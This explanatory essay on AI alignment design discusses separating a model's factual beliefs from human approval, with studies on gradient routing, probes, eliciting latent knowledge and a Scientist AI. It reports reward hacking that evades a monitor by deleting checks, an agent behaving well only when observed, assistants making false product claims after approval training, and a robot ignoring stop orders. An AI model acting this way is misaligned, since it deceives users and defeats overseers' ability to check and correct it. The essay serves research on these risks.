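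To see how large the effect could be, suppose that of a million possible designs for a city's transit system, 1,000 are sound and look sound to inspectors, and another 9,000 look sound but are not. A system that searches only for designs the inspectors will approve picks one of these 10,000. Its design is sound with probability 0.1, and passing inspection does not raise that probability. Another system uses only engineering criteria and finds a sound design half the time. If its bad designs look sound no more often than other bad designs do (about 0.9 percent of the time), then a design of its that passes inspection is sound with probability 0.99.

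Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A reversed sign could make a system that knows what people value pursue the opposite, and the result could be far worse than the same error in a system that solves abstract puzzles. Knowing human psychology would also make it easier for a system to manipulate people or hide its activity from them. They add that a detailed model of a person might itself have morally relevant experiences.

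They acknowledge that avoiding human models has serious drawbacks. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want; a transit system, for example, exists to serve people. Even a collection of puzzles contains some information about its designers. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks. It would also be harder for humans to oversee an agent's reasoning, since the agent would be likely to learn about its overseers.

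An agent can learn some facts only from people. No instrument measures how much pain a patient feels, for example, so an agent that treats every human report as suspect would learn nothing about whether a painkiller works. The designer could put such reports in Z and keep only choices and ratings in Y. This is probably the most practical version of a cut, but it moves a model of human error into the trusted module, because reports can be wrong too. For example, the drivers with the outdated map would also have told the agent that the road was blocked.

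### Better facts can still lead to the wrong plan

Protecting the world model does not change how the agent chooses between plans. In the road example, the agent takes the detour with or without the cut, though for different reasons.

An accurate world model can make a wrong estimate of values more harmful, because it helps the agent find plans that the estimate overrates. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does great harm but gets the highest score because of this error. An agent that compares 10 randomly chosen plans will pick such a plan about 1 percent of the time. This rises to 63 percent with 1,000 plans and above 99.99 percent with 10,000.

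Training can also lead a model to exploit errors in an evaluation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both its solution and the program that tested it, so it could cheat, for instance by replacing the test with one that always passed or by deleting the check that it had used each number only once. A monitor could detect only the tests that always passed. When Ward and colleagues penalized what the monitor flagged, those tests disappeared, but the model deleted the check in about 26 percent of its attempts. Someone who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

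One argument for the cut is that correct facts make bad plans easier for people to catch. If someone asks why the agent is taking the detour, an agent with a cut can report that the road is open, and the misinformed driver learns of the mistake. Designers can also limit the search, or require a plan to do well under many possible values of θ. That requirement helps only while the agent is unsure about θ, and after 30 misinformed drivers the cut posterior puts more than 90 percent probability on a preference that nobody has.

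### When a person tells the agent to stop

A person who shouts "stop" may have seen a danger that the sensors missed. Suppose the agent's sensors put the probability of danger at 0.01, and the person shouts with probability 0.95 if there is danger and 0.02 if there is not. Stopping has a loss of 1 and an accident has a loss of 20. Under Bayes' rule, the shout raises the probability of danger to 0.32 and the expected loss from continuing to 6.5, so the agent stops. If a cut keeps the shout from changing the probability of danger, the expected loss from continuing stays at 0.2, and the agent's estimate of the danger gives it no reason to stop.

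It may still stop because it takes the shout as evidence of what the person wants, but this depends on which preferences its model of the person allows. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this dependence in simulations. A robot receives orders from a noisily rational person, estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and does whatever those preferences favour, even if it differs from the latest order. If its model of the person is correct, the robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, and its long-run advantage is larger if the person makes more mistakes.

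Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models. In their simulations, ten features of the options mattered to the person. A robot whose model omitted some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than one with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model of preferences. A wrong estimate of how consistently the person chooses made no difference to a robot that used maximum likelihood, but could change the actions of one that used the full posterior.

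One result of these experiments suggests what a cut could do, although the experiments did not involve a wrong or protected world model. The robot follows an order only if the ordered action is best under at least one set of preferences in its model. If an agent is wrongly sure that the road ahead is clear, an emergency stop may be a poor choice under every set of preferences it considers. It would then ignore an order to stop, even from someone who can see the danger.

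Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it received. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should nearly always pass this check, so frequent failures indicate a wrong model. If the robot fails often, it continues to obey. In the simulations, this rule improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete.

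Designers can also make the agent respond to "stop" in the same way whatever it infers. Alternatively, they can treat warnings as sensor data and measure their reliability, so that the agent learns about danger from people but still does not infer facts from their ratings. A cut also helps here because a person cannot steer the agent's beliefs by lying about the facts.

### Neural networks have no labelled modules

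So far, the agent has had separate parameters for facts and values. But a neural network stores everything it learns in its weights, and nothing marks which weights represent facts. During training, a program calculates the *gradient*, which is how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The nearest counterpart of a cut has two parts. A predictor with weights φ learns to predict sensor data, with error L_Z. A *reward head*, a small network with weights θ, takes the predictor's internal activity as input and learns to predict human ratings, with error L_Y. If both parts train together, the gradient for the predictor's weights is

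$$\nabla_\varphi L_Z(\varphi) + \nabla_\varphi L_Y(\theta,\varphi).$$

The second term corresponds to the feedback term in a Bayesian model. It changes the predictor in whatever way makes the ratings easier to predict. A *stop-gradient* operation removes this term by passing the predictor's activity forward to the reward head while blocking corrections from flowing back. Training the predictor first and then freezing its weights also prevents feedback. Because the network has only one set of weights, both methods are closer to plugging in a single estimate of φ than to computing a full cut posterior.

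A *probe* has the same design. It is a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity to judge, for example, whether a statement is true. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examined language models that reinforcement learning had trained to give the same verdict on every question. A probe fitted before this training and then frozen could still detect the truth from the models' internal activity. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that a probe can stay largely reliable even when training uses its score, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. Another study it cites found that training can rotate the direction in which a network encodes this information, so a probe may need refitting if the network keeps learning.

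### Deciding which data may change which weights

*Gradient routing* allows finer control by letting an engineer specify which weights each piece of training data may change. The program blocks the gradient for the other weights, but the whole network can still contribute to the output. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on images, language and a simple game.

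Three later projects developed the method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information reaches the weights the method is supposed to protect. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built removable modules into language models with up to 5 billion parameters. Ward and colleagues used routing to confine cheating to a part they could remove after training.

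| Work | What the training confined to one part | What leaked or went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Handwritten digits 0–4 and 5–9, in separate halves of a compressed code | Very little: from the half for 5–9, a decoder produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4 |
| Cloud and colleagues | Virology, in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters | Removing the part also damaged general text prediction; after brief retraining, the error remained 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on general text |
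| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish, in a bilingual model with 64 million parameters | 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (pieces of words) taught the protected weights as much as 965,000 would in ordinary training, or 0.7 percent |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, in a model with 0.8 billion parameters | With half the data unlabelled, the model without a subject's module still predicted that subject as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training |
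| Ward and colleagues | Cheating on arithmetic puzzles, in a model with 8 billion parameters | Almost no cheating remained after removal; without routing, removing the same part left cheating in about 22 percent of attempts |

Experiments by Shilov and colleagues and by Roland and colleagues show that the method can work without perfect labels. Once part of a network has specialized in a subject, unlabelled data on that subject mostly change that part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell as their models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards. Absorption would be valuable for a cut because nobody could label every human judgment in a large collection of text.

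The 60 percent figure for Roland and colleagues reflects general knowledge as well as leakage, because a model can predict some of a virology paper just by knowing English and general science. When they instead removed the labelled data before training, the unlabelled half was enough to reach 85 percent. They also deliberately let some data on each special subject change the shared weights, because this made the model better at that subject. Their method is therefore more like a partial cut than a full one.

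Cloud and colleagues tested a game that is closer to the problem of human feedback. An agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost, but its supervisors saw which one it had reached in only some episodes. In those episodes, they rewarded it for diamonds and penalized it for ghosts. Trained this way, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise. With routing, the observed episodes trained a separate module for each goal, and the agent behaved as intended when only the diamond module was used. With supervision in 5 percent of episodes, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision.

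These experiments put unwanted knowledge or behaviour in one part so that engineers could remove that part, and none of them separated facts from human approval. An agent with a cut would need to keep both parts, because it needs the human model to choose its actions. Roland and colleagues say that a clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap substantially. Facts and approval overlap in this way, since people usually approve of an answer partly because it is true. Roland and colleagues also say they do not know whether later training on human feedback would preserve or erode the separation.

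### A reporter that says what people would believe

Even if the separation works perfectly and the predictor is accurate, people still need a way to find out what the predictor has learned. The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why this is difficult. In their example, a vault contains a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a separate *reporter* uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter learns from questions that people have answered.

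At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. One translates what the predictor has learned about the vault, and the other infers what a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers match as long as people can tell what is happening. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is still there.

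Training may even favour the imitator. Suppose people answered 10,000 training questions and a trick fooled them on 50. The imitator matches all 10,000 answers, while the translator matches 9,950. The imitator may also be easy to learn, because a predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of what people believe. This is another reason to consider Kumar and Garrabrant's advice, since a predictor that contained little information about people would be less useful to the imitator.

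Freezing the predictor does not help, because the fault lies in the reporter, which belongs to the suspect module that a cut leaves unprotected.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalizing complex or slow reporters, and describe situations in which each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their examples do not show that imitation is the usual result. Frozen probes often recover the truth from today's models when the models' own answers are false. But researchers can check these probes only on questions whose answers they know, and the reporter problem concerns questions that people cannot answer correctly.

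### Does approval training change beliefs or only statements?

A deliberate cut would matter less if training on human approval did not change a model's knowledge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit* with shopping assistants. Each assistant had information about the cheapest of three products, and the customer wanted to know whether a product had a certain feature. The table shows how often one 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

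| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims did. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. The evidence is limited because answering a multiple-choice question is also a way of making a claim. The facts were in the model's instructions, so the experiment also provides little evidence about knowledge stored in its weights.

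Work on the internal activity of language models gives some support to the same conclusion. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and often includes training on human preferences. The locations where the models stored simple facts hardly changed, and the direction in their internal activity that separates true from false statements stayed similar. Copying internal activity from the original model into the assistant almost always still worked, but copying it the other way often failed. Post-training had therefore added new representations without destroying the old ones.

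Other kinds of training do change what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models adopt characters whose beliefs differ from modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who believed that the Sun orbits the Earth. Prompts, examples and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on their internal representations of truth. A method designed to train a character shifted those representations slightly, and *emergent misalignment* shifted them most. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

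*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after training implanted false facts in a model, probes of its internal activity classified those facts as true and the original, correct facts as false. So training can change the weights that store knowledge. If people consistently rated the same false claim highly, enough training on those ratings might make the model represent it as true, although none of these studies tested that.

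Present evidence suggests that approval training mainly affects what models say. This weakens the case for a cut in one way, since a model's knowledge of the facts seems to stay intact without one. But it makes the reporter problem more pressing, because people usually see only a model's statements.

### An AI that only explains and predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more radical separation. Its "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would handle uncertainty in a Bayesian way, by considering many theories at once. Training would reward good explanations instead of answers that please people.

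Such a system would avoid several of the problems above. Without goals, it would have no reason to rig its evidence or search for plans that exploit errors in a rating. It could also treat a human statement as an event to explain. If three drivers said that the road was blocked, it would infer that they believed it, and then weigh an actual blockage against other causes, such as an outdated map. This is the opposite of a cut, since people's statements would inform the world model, but only through a theory of why people make them.

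That theory could also be wrong, for example if none of the theories considered allows for outdated maps. Considering many theories reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. People would also act on the system's answers, and their actions would affect the data it receives later.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. It would need a model of what counts as harm, which depends on people's values as well as on the facts.
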